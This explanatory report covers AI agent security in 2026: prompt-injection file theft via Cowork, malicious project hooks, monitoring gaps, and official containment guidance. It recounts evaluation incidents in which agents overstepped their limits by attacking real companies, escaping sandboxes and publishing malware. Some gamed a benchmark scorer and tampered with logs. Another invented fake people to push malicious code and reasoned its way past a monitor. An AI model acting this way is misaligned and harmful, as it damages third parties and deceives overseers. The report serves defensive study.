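In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor showed that an outsider could steal users' files through it. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connects a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a file that contains hidden instructions. Cowork follows the instructions and sends a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers to the attacker's Anthropic account. No step required human approval. The main demonstration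 used Haiku, a smaller Claude model, but PromptArmor also succeeded against Opus 4.5 with a different document.

The virtual machine worked as designed. Claude's code stayed inside it and read only the folder the user had shared. Cowork's network rule also worked as written. It checked only the destination of traffic, and it allowed Anthropic's domain because Cowork needs it to function. But all of Anthropic's customers use that domain. The key sent with the request determined which account received the file, and the hidden instructions supplied the attacker's key, so the file went to the attacker's account.

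Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing everything the domain offers. Its own domain accepted file uploads to any customer's account. To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes a request to Anthropic only if it carries the token issued for that session, so it rejects requests that use someone else's key. Anthropic's servers couldn't easily make this check, because a request from Cowork looks the same as a request from any other customer's program.

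The repair covers only Anthropic's domain. A company might also allow GitHub, where anyone can open an account and store files. Anthropic warns that allowing such a broad domain can let data leak out. The Git proxy in the web version of Claude Code is a better approach because it checks which repository and branch will receive the data. But somebody has to build a similar check for each service, and many companies will find it easier to leave the domain off the list of allowed domains.

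Anthropic knew about the problem before Cowork existed. Security researcher Johann Rehberger described it in claude.ai in October 2025, in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. PromptArmor writes that Anthropic acknowledged his report but didn't fix the flaw. Anthropic's account from May lists the Cowork leak among risks "we missed" and credits an outside disclosure, without mentioning the earlier report. Anthropic therefore also failed to act on a warning, and the flaw carried over into a product whose users are less able to notice an attack.

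### Code that ran before the user agreed

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. In *Caught in the Hook*, Aviv Donenfeld and Oded Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point report three ways a malicious project could do harm before the developer had properly agreed to anything. They explain that a project can include settings for Claude Code so that a team can share them. Anyone who can change the project can therefore change the settings.

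In July 2025, they reported that a project's hooks ran as soon as the developer clicked "Yes, proceed", although the dialog had suggested that Claude Code would ask again before running anything. Their September report showed that a project could start commands before the developer had time to read the dialog. In October, they reported that a project could make Claude Code send the developer's Anthropic key to an address specified in the project, before the developer had decided whether to proceed. Anthropic fixed the flaws in 36, 19 and 61 days, respectively.

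Anthropic describes what seem to be the same cases but says that the hooks ran before the dialog appeared. The difference affects the remedy. If the hooks ran too early, Anthropic only had to delay them. If they ran after a click, as Donenfeld and Vanunu observed, the dialog also had to explain what the click would permit. Anthropic eventually did both. It rewrote the warning and now waits for the developer's answer before processing the project's settings.

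This code ran without any decision by the model, so better model training wouldn't have helped. The hooks also run outside the sandbox, so it wouldn't have stopped them. A developer who opens an unfamiliar project can get more protection by running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine that holds no valuable credentials.

### What security teams could no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection software on their staff's computers to watch for suspicious programs and file changes. The isolation that confines Claude to Cowork's virtual machine also stops this software from monitoring what happens inside it. The software detects the virtual machine as one large process and can't distinguish Claude sorting invoices from Claude copying them. Cloud sessions are even less visible because they don't run on the company's computers.

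Logs partly make up for this. At first, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* told administrators that Cowork's activity appeared in neither the audit logs nor the Compliance API, through which companies retrieve records. Harmonic Security reports that Enterprise customers have been able to retrieve full session transcripts since 26 August 2026, though the audit log still omits Cowork. A transcript lets an investigator reconstruct a leak, but only after the data has left. Anthropic adds that when a manipulated agent transfers data, the log may show only a successful, authorized request.

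OpenAI (2026) describes how its security team combines both kinds of evidence for Codex. The endpoint software reports that something unusual happened on a computer, and the agent's log shows what the user had asked for and which actions somebody approved. An AI model compares the two and passes its findings to the staff. Endpoint software can watch Codex because it runs as an ordinary program on the employee's computer. A full virtual machine isolates the agent more strongly but hides its activity from that software.

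### Did standard isolation hold?

Anthropic's general conclusion from these cases is that the standard components held in every deployment it describes, while its own additions had flaws. The standard components include gVisor and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Many experts have attacked and repaired both for years. Anthropic's additions include the network proxy in Cowork and the startup process of Claude Code.

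The incidents appear to fit this rule, since in none of them did code break out of gVisor or a virtual machine. The security company Pluto Security also judged that Cowork's virtual machine protected the user's computer well. But the Cowork leak is weak evidence against custom software. The problem was the list of approved domains, and a standard proxy with the same list would also have let the file through. The phishing exercise tested neither standard nor custom components, because the agent needed only the access it already had.

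The record also doesn't show how strong the standard parts are, because the attackers didn't need to break them. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, though Anthropic doesn't say which sandbox or how. A later section covers security tests in which isolation failed. The rule is still sensible advice for a company deciding whether to write its own sandbox, but it doesn't justify less caution once a well-known product is in place.

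### Codex's defaults

OpenAI's Codex gives users more protection by default, with its sandbox on and network access off. For a project without version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode.

Codex also makes the project's Git folder read-only, so a runaway script shouldn't be able to erase the project's history along with its files. Claude Code's sandbox protects only a few parts of that folder. The developer who lost 48,000 files also lost the stored history, which Codex's rule is meant to prevent. The drawback is that the agent presumably has to ask before saving a new version in Git.

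In the cloud version of Codex, secrets are available while the environment installs the software it needs, and Codex removes them before the agent starts. An injected instruction therefore can't make the agent leak them. But the agent also can't run a test that requires a database login, unless the company gives it another way to log in.

Turning on network access in Codex can undo much of this. If a user does so without also enabling the separate network proxy, commands can contact any address. OpenAI's own staff use a list of approved and blocked domains, and unfamiliar domains need approval. These rules again restrict destinations, so a company that copies them still has to check what services each approved domain offers. OpenAI also sets the limits centrally, and its engineers can't switch the sandbox off.

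Neither company has published how often its sandbox prevents harm, so this comparison covers only their settings. On that basis, Codex has the advantage mainly for users who keep the defaults.

### Ordinary mistakes that damaged DeepSeek's sandboxes

The Chinese developer DeepSeek runs agents in sandboxes to train and test its models. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that one section of its sandbox system starts about 3 million sandboxes a day. At that scale, a fault that affects one sandbox in a million would occur about three times a day.

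Some agents damaged the system without trying to. One searched every file in the file system, read a special file that the kernel provides, and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another was supposed to send attack commands to a separate practice machine but ran them in its own container, which also crashed the kernel. A third started a command that prints text endlessly, and the system recorded tens of gigabytes of output.

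Other agents were looking for answers to their tasks in places they weren't meant to search. After DeepSeek restricted access to certain files, one agent tried to get around the restriction and corrupted the file system, which then shut down. Training rewards agents for solving tasks, so agents in training may look for loopholes more often than a company's agents do. The endless output and the misdirected commands could happen at any company that uses agents.

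DeepSeek's containers share the kernel of the machine they run on, so a kernel crash in one can stop the others. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a crash there would usually leave the others running. But one machine can hold up to 3,200 of DeepSeek's containers and only up to 800 of its small virtual machines, which also start more slowly. Huang and colleagues added controls on files and network access, but they say these aren't a general defense against destructive behavior such as triggering kernel bugs.

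### Which limit helps against which cause

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises companies to isolate agents' work, restrict network access and protect credentials. Companies can also limit agents to read-only access to a folder, a database or a whole service. The table compares what each limit does about mistakes, harmful instructions from a user, and manipulation.

| Limit | Mistake | Harmful instruction | Manipulation |
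|---|---|---|---|
| Files: only the folders the task needs | Protects everything outside those folders | Helps if the user can't widen the access | Reduces what an attacker can steal or ruin |
| Network: only approved destinations | Stops commands to unlisted services, but not local damage | Stops the agent from sending data out, though the user may have other ways | Blocks most theft if the rule also checks the receiving account |
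| Credentials: narrow, short-lived or absent | Stops changes that the credential doesn't permit | Keeps the agent within the user's own rights if the credential carries them | Leaves less to steal and less to misuse |
| Read-only access | Prevents deletion and unwanted changes | Prevents sabotage, but not copying | Prevents sabotage, but not leaks |

Limits on credentials help in all three cases. The server that receives the request enforces them, so they hold even when the agent runs on a computer with no sandbox. The network limit helps most against theft and read-only access helps most against destruction, so a company worried about both risks needs both limits. For example, an agent that summarizes sales figures could have read-only access to the sales database and no way to contact an outside address, though it could still report the wrong total.

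The entries in the harmful instructions column depend on who controls the settings. A developer who means harm can turn off an optional sandbox, and a careless one may do so because Docker won't run. The limits hold against either developer only if an administrator sets them or the server enforces them. They offer no protection when the attacker runs the agent, as in the extortion and spying cases.

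None of the four limits would have stopped DeepSeek's agent from filling the storage with text, because it wrote only inside its permitted area, contacted nobody and used no credentials. Preventing this requires a cap on the storage, memory and running time each agent can use.

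## Security tests in which AI models broke into real companies

In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI models had attacked real organizations or people during security tests. Anthropic mistakenly believed that its test environments had no internet connection, which shows that a boundary can fail because nobody checked that it was there. OpenAI had isolated its models, but they got out. AISI had deliberately let its models use the internet.

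Developers run such tests to learn how well a model can hack. A common form is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The models were therefore told to attack something, and in the Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI tests they also ran without the filters that normally block misuse.

### A simulation with an open internet connection

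Anthropic started looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed its own on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and entered the systems of three organizations. All six runs used environments from Irregular, a company that builds security tests. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access. Neither company had checked carefully enough to notice.

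Four of the six runs hit the same company. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, which shared a name with a real company's web domain, so it attacked the real company. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. According to Anthropic's later overview, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually recognized in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this never led it to stop.

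Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Its target was the fictional company in the test, but 15 real systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that scan new packages. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the vendor's database. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

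In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It treated everything it found as part of the exercise until it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the task. The model then concluded that the target was real and ended its attack, which did not happen in any of the other five runs.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this doesn't measure how often Claude attacks real companies when it can. Anthropic had selected runs in which Claude might have got online, and its July report doesn't give the number that actually had a connection.

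The July review also missed a set of runs, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for the research organization METR. In one, from January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system. OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that the model gained administrator access, changed settings and read personal information. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

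### What the models took to be real

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because it thought Claude had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It revised this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. The PocketOS agent's "confession" was also weak evidence, because it was only the agent's own account.

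In one test of the Mythos 5 run, Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result without the rest of the conversation. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet. Mythos 5 could therefore recognize the evidence, but it interpreted it differently during the task.

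The researchers also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without them. If the model had simply been mistaken, better evidence should have changed what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

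Anthropic attributes this to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in favor of what it is already doing, and to recklessness, in which it tends to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. A list of permitted targets might therefore have prevented the records from being deleted, but none of Anthropic's prompts included one.

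In July, Anthropic cautiously treated the run in which the research model stopped its attack as a sign that newer models behave better. When the researchers later replayed that run, the model continued its attack in most cases, so the original stop may have been luck. Anthropic has since found other support for its view. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that their environment was simulated, which was true in this test.

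Reminders became less effective within a few turns. A message limiting the exercise to the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. In Yang and colleagues' test of permission checks, one sentence about scope was enough to end out-of-scope actions, but the tasks, such as cancelling a job, were presumably much shorter than Anthropic's runs, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A company can't assume that an instruction given at the start of a long task will still have much effect near the end.

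### OpenAI and Hugging Face

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes a much larger attack. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. The agents escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in a software product that OpenAI used, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Companies therefore can't assume that standard components will always contain agents, as they did in Anthropic's products.

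According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a Modal Labs customer's environment and an account at another service. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring, and gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems.

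OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, to study the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July. Forlini reports that the two groups identified 1,200 agents that had turned a file-sharing system into a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages on it. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents' goal was to steal the benchmark's answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems as intended. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. They also tampered with the logs of their own actions, and investigators can rely on such logs only if the agent cannot change them.

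The difficulty of the benchmark probably contributed. Its makers suspected that some tasks were impossible, and the hardest 22% accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI's training may have contributed too. In one training run, agents learned to probe their environment when their tools didn't work, and some received rewards for solutions they found that way. Stronger isolation would limit what such an agent can reach, but the agent would still tend to probe its environment when its tools fail.

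In ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asks OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study. OpenAI published a 37-page report in August, but Forlini notes that it leaves out the prompt the agents received. Without the prompt, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had told the agents which systems were off limits.

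### A test with internet access on purpose

AISI's case began on 25 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who also received suspicious code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended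 on people being alert.

Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (about 3%). The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. Part of the 21% may therefore be due to the influence of a single run.

An error in AISI's prompt sometimes led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. The error doesn't fully explain the attacks, because the agent also exceeded that scope in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, since it had assumed that trained models didn't need this instruction.

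The institute and Anthropic published separate investigations in October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used simulated copies of the exercise and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but less prominent problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine Mythos 5 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes the company as calling the invented people "a severe form of dishonesty".

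Newer Claude models attacked less often in these investigations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models realize they are being tested. If the models do realize this, the improvement may not carry over to real work. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer model attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did.

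Less is public about the other cases. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had gone online during a security test and broken into an outside company's systems, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). Days later, researchers found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had left its test sandbox to look up answers on GitHub.

### How long the attacks went unnoticed

| Test | Earliest known activity | When the tester found out | How |
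|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | 23–24 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August at the earliest | Collecting records for METR |
| OpenAI | May; main attack from 8 July | 20 July | An investigation after an alert the day before |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about unusual outgoing data |

The earliest attack in Anthropic's July report had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the one from January for about seven. Anthropic had the evidence in its transcripts, but nobody had looked for this problem. The organizations that Claude entered hadn't detected the intrusions either. Real-time monitoring would have helped, as would routinely searching finished runs for connections to outside addresses.

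OpenAI received warnings before the main attack. In May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to the message board, but the people on call decided the test could continue. The main attack began 11 days later, so stopping the test in June would probably have prevented it.

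Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents exploited another weakness to get deeper into the company's own systems. OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

This sequence is hard to reconcile with suspicions that AI companies staged the incidents for publicity or to influence regulation. In *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier also rejects the idea that companies set their models up to fail.

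AISI noticed within about three days and stopped every run within an hour of the alert, which came from general security monitoring that wasn't designed to track agents' actions. OpenAI's monitoring also produced an alert, in June, so the difference was partly in how people responded. A company that sets up such alerts should decide in advance who may stop an agent and how much evidence they need. If the person on call has to be sure that something is wrong before stopping the agent, it will keep running while they investigate.

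All three testers changed their practices. Anthropic halted its hacking tests on 23 July and has since added requirements for outside partners and monitors that can block actions as they happen. OpenAI extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and tool use, strengthened the isolation of its test models and paused some work on new models. AISI stopped its riskiest tests for about two months. It resumed most testing around 1 October with tighter internet limits, live monitoring and redesigned exercises, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

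### An order, a mistake or overstepping?

Every model in these tests was told to attack, but the instructions weren't harmful like those from the criminals and spies. The testers wanted an attack on a fictional network, which would have hurt nobody. No outsider manipulated the models, although Anthropic unintentionally misled Claude by telling it that there was no internet access.

Opus 4.7's attack was mostly a mistake about authorization. Opus 4.7 relied on a similar name, as the agent did in the "cancel my job" case. But its reasoning showed that it knew the company was real, and it still didn't check whether the company had agreed to the test. The research model's attack also began with a mistake, and the model stopped when it recognized this.

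OpenAI's agents overstepped to get a scorer to accept answers they expected it to reject, and they hid what they had done. In the AISI test, Mythos 5 went far beyond retrieving a flag when it invented people to pressure a maintainer, even if it thought some of those involved were simulated.

The PyPI attack doesn't fit either label well. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet was simulated, which sounds like an honest mistake, but stronger evidence to the contrary hardly changed what it did. It may have believed this partly because it was trying to finish the task. Better information usually prevents honest mistakes, but when an agent can explain that information away, the company needs to contain it, for example on a network with no route out.

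The tester remains responsible whichever of these labels is used. Willison (2026) writes that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies", which treats the agents' actions as the institute's own. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, quotes Kok Tin Gan, head of the security company NyxLab, who argues that people who give an AI a goal and let it choose the method shouldn't be surprised when its actions fall outside what they intended.

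### What carries over to an ordinary company

Most companies will never ask an agent to break into anything, and the products they buy have safeguards that the test models lacked. Anthropic found that the misuse filters in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of its main incidents, and that Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. An assistant for processing invoices therefore seems unlikely to attack a stranger's server.

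A company's own agent, however, may not need to break in to do damage. Anthropic ran its tests on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, so Claude first had to find or steal credentials. An agent at work often starts with valid credentials for important systems. The PocketOS agent needed no hacking skill to delete a production database with one request.

Companies can also make Anthropic's mistake of assuming that an environment is isolated. As a simple check, they can run an ordinary program inside the environment that tries to reach an outside address, and start the agent only if the attempt fails. The check has to cover every machine the agent can reach. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the exercise, so a check from its starting point alone might have found nothing wrong. Companies also have to repeat the check after each change to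 the network, especially if another company manages part of it.

Several of the attacks began when an agent couldn't finish its task in the permitted way. Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its target, some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that there was no permitted solution, and parts of ExploitGym may have been impossible. The same thing happens in ordinary work when a password has expired or a file is missing. The PocketOS agent, for example, ran into a credential mismatch. A company can reduce the pressure to break the rules by giving the agent an easy way to report that it is stuck and accepting that report as a valid result. When the early version of Opus 4.6 couldn't reach its target, it tried to abandon the exercise but had no way to do so, and it went on to break into a real system.

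A company that uses a second AI model to watch its agents should also consider what that model reads. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine an agent's written reasoning after the fact. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Auto mode's classifier avoids this weakness by judging actions without seeing the agent's explanations. Since reasoning can also reveal an intention before the agent acts on it, a company may want to use both kinds of monitor.

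The danger can continue after an agent is stopped. In a separate test on 19 July, another of OpenAI's internal models found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. AISI's later agents also started using accounts that an earlier one had opened. Before starting another agent in the same environment, a company has to revoke every credential the previous agent could have copied and close any accounts it created.

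## Official guidance on limiting, stopping and recovering from agent failures

Governments recommended many precautions in 2026, including revoking old credentials before starting another agent. Two non-binding public documents cover these precautions in detail.

The first is guidance on adopting agents, written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies. One of the five, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), announced it on 1 May. It is for governments, critical infrastructure operators and businesses, whether they build, sell or use agents. According to its disclaimer, it is general material and not legal advice.

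The second is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by NIST (the US standards agency), the NSA (a US intelligence agency) and CISA, after that summer's break-ins during security tests. "Super intelligence" is the US government's preferred term for AI, and the document's definition of an agent would cover an ordinary coding agent. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organizations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they "may also apply" to companies that use such agents.

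### Before, during and after an incident

The six agencies want companies to start agents on low-risk tasks and widen their access gradually. They say the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records.

During an incident, monitoring should automatically restrict the agent's permissions, and a person should be able to interrupt the agent. Afterwards, the company should be able to trace what the agent did, reverse it where possible and identify who is responsible. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the Australian centre's parent agency, repeated that companies need a way to halt agents and reverse their actions.

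The October document lists ten practices. The two on preparation include stating the task's limits clearly, running drills, and giving outsiders a way to report problems. Companies should also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. The two detection practices cover monitoring for unexpected activity and securing the monitors. The two response practices are to preserve evidence and to shut down the unwanted activity. For recovery, a company should check and strengthen containment before the agent resumes. The last three practices concern reporting to affected parties, the government and the public.

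*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the practices also recommend involving executives in decisions to pause or restart a project, and caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that leading developers do almost exactly that because people can't read so much data.

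The two documents differ in which failures they cover. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an agent taking significant "uninstructed" actions that break its operator's limits. PocketOS's deletion would fit this definition, but EchoLeak would not, because a planted instruction still counts as an instruction. The six-agency guidance covers mistakes, harmful requests and manipulation. An employee who sees an agent overwriting records usually can't tell which of these is the cause, so it makes sense to stop the agent first and classify the incident later.

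### A separate identity for each agent

The six agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with its own keys or certificates. Under their guidance, a registry lists every agent and its permitted role, and other systems reject any agent or key that isn't on the list. Staff regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running, which should expose forgotten ones.

An agent's credentials should cover only its task and expire when the task ends. For an especially powerful action, the agent should receive extra rights just before it needs them and lose them immediately afterwards.

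The guidance also recommends that agents provide fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged request. For example, the software running the agent can sign each request with a private key it never shares, and the server can check the signature. Unlike a bearer token, a token protected this way can't be used by someone who copies it without the key. If Railway had required such proof, PocketOS's agent couldn't have used the token it found unless it also had the matching key.

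### A wrong change to a customer database

Suppose a company has 100,000 customers, and an employee asks an agent to update the email addresses of the 10,000 who live in Scotland. The new addresses are in a spreadsheet that lists every customer. The agent writes a script that ignores the region column and reads each address from one row too low, so every customer gets the next customer's address. The script changes 50 records a second and would take about 33 minutes to change the whole database.

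Requiring approval before the agent starts could prevent all the damage. An employee who expects 10,000 changes might notice a request for 100,000. The employee could spot the other fault only if the request showed some names beside their new addresses. Most testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command, so the company needs other limits too.

A narrow credential could let the agent change only the email addresses of Scottish customers. The database would then reject the other 90,000 changes, and the agent couldn't touch names or payment details. The number of wrong addresses that remain depends on when the agent stops. The figures below assume that Scottish customers are spread evenly through the database and that the script carries on after a rejection.

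| When the script stops | Wrong addresses, broad credential | Wrong addresses, narrow credential |
|---|---|---|
| When it reaches the end | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| After five minutes, when a person responds to an alert | 15,000 | about 1,500 |
| After 500 attempted changes, automatically | 500 | about 50 |

Closing the agent's window may not stop the script, because it could be running on another machine. Revoking the agent's credential should make the database refuse further requests, but some systems accept a token until it expires, and a database may keep an open connection working after someone changes the password. Staff therefore also have to close open connections. If they forget, a token that expires after ten minutes limits the script to at most 30,000 attempts, provided the database checks the token at each one.

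If the agent had the broad credential and the automatic stop worked, 500 addresses would be wrong. Staff could correct only those addresses if a log listed each change with the old value. Without the log, they might have to restore last night's copy of the database and lose today's orders.

To protect such logs, the six agencies recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to the logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a human has reviewed it. The PocketOS deletion showed that backups need the same protection.

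The six-agency guidance never mentions backups. It recommends rollback, but for returning a system to "known-good agent behaviours", which wouldn't restore lost data such as a customer's address. It also tells companies to manage agents within their existing security programs. A good program includes backups, but a company that used the guidance as its only checklist could miss them and have no way to recover deleted data. The October document lists "clean recovery baselines" among established precautions.

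Staff should probably make the repair themselves, because the agent might try to undo its mistake by moving every address back one row, including the 99,500 that were still correct. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted by TechTarget, warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it.

### If the agent uses the employee's login

If the agent works under the employee's own login, the first step to fail is identifying the agent's changes. Suppose the employee had corrected 60 addresses by hand that morning and the agent had made 500 other changes. The log would show 560 changes by the same person, and reversing them all would also undo the employee's 60 corrections. Staff may be able to separate the two groups by time or speed, but that takes longer and is less certain.

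Revoking access is also harder when the agent uses an employee's login. Doing so locks out the employee, who may be the person best able to explain what the agent was supposed to do, and stops any other program that uses the same login. Staff might therefore hesitate while the script keeps running. The agent is also no longer restricted by a narrow credential, so it can change whatever the employee can, and a limit of 500 changes that applies only to agents wouldn't be triggered.

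Backups still work, as long as the employee's login can't delete them. The company can also still benefit from on-behalf-of tokens, which limit an agent to the rights of the employee it works for, if each token names both the agent and the employee. Staff can then revoke the agent's access without affecting the employee's.

### After data has left the company

Suppose the invoicing program runs before staff have restored the addresses and emails 40 invoices to the wrong customers. Restoring the database corrects later invoices but doesn't recall the 40 already sent. The company can ask the recipients to delete them but can't check that they did. It can replace a leaked password within minutes, but not a customer's home address or purchase history.

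The company can protect this information only before the emails go out. For example, it could hold outgoing invoices after any large change to customer records until someone has checked a sample. The six agencies' recommendation to require human approval before data leaves the network has the same purpose.

Reporting can limit further harm. A customer who receives someone else's invoice may be the first to notice the problem, so the channel for outside reports could help the company learn of it hours sooner. The company can then warn the 40 people whose details it exposed, which data protection law may require regardless of what the voluntary practices recommend.

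Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the October practices leave victims exposed. Under the practices, organizations should coordinate with affected parties, but the practices are voluntary, so victims can't use them to demand information or compensation.

### Cost, lost usefulness and speed

The six-agency guidance contains more than a hundred recommendations and doesn't rank them. A large bank may already have staff who manage identities and logs, but a company of ten people probably doesn't. The agencies' advice to use existing security programs reduces the cost, since most companies already issue accounts and revoke them when people leave. A small company could begin with a narrow credential and a separate backup, which provided much of the protection in the example and need no new kind of software. Logs are harder to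 use because, as the agencies admit, agents' logs can be very large and repetitive, which makes useful information difficult to find.

The agencies also say that organizations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". By that rule, the agent in the example should never have had write access to customer records. Many companies already give agents such work and would lose much of the benefit by stopping. The agencies accept this loss and want companies to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security methods mature. They also suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, and an ordinary, tested import program could have updated the addresses. But they recommend safeguards for high-impact actions too, which suggests that they expect companies to use agents for more than low-risk work.

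People may respond too slowly for these measures to help. Trent (2026), in *We're Still Running 1990 Incident Response in a 2026 World*, criticizes response plans for still assuming that a person will read the alert, work out what is affected, isolate the machine and restore the backup. PocketOS's agent needed only nine seconds to do its damage. The October practices address this by asking organizations to plan responses to defined situations in advance and enforce them automatically. CISA has since asked for faster containment of attackers' agents too, according to Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

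Automatic stops can also interrupt correct work. The limit of 500 changes would have stopped a correct update of 10,000 addresses. Raising the limit to 10,000 would let that update finish, but a faulty script with a broad credential could then make 20 times as many wrong changes before it stops. It might be better to keep the low limit and have a person check the first 500 changes before allowing the rest.

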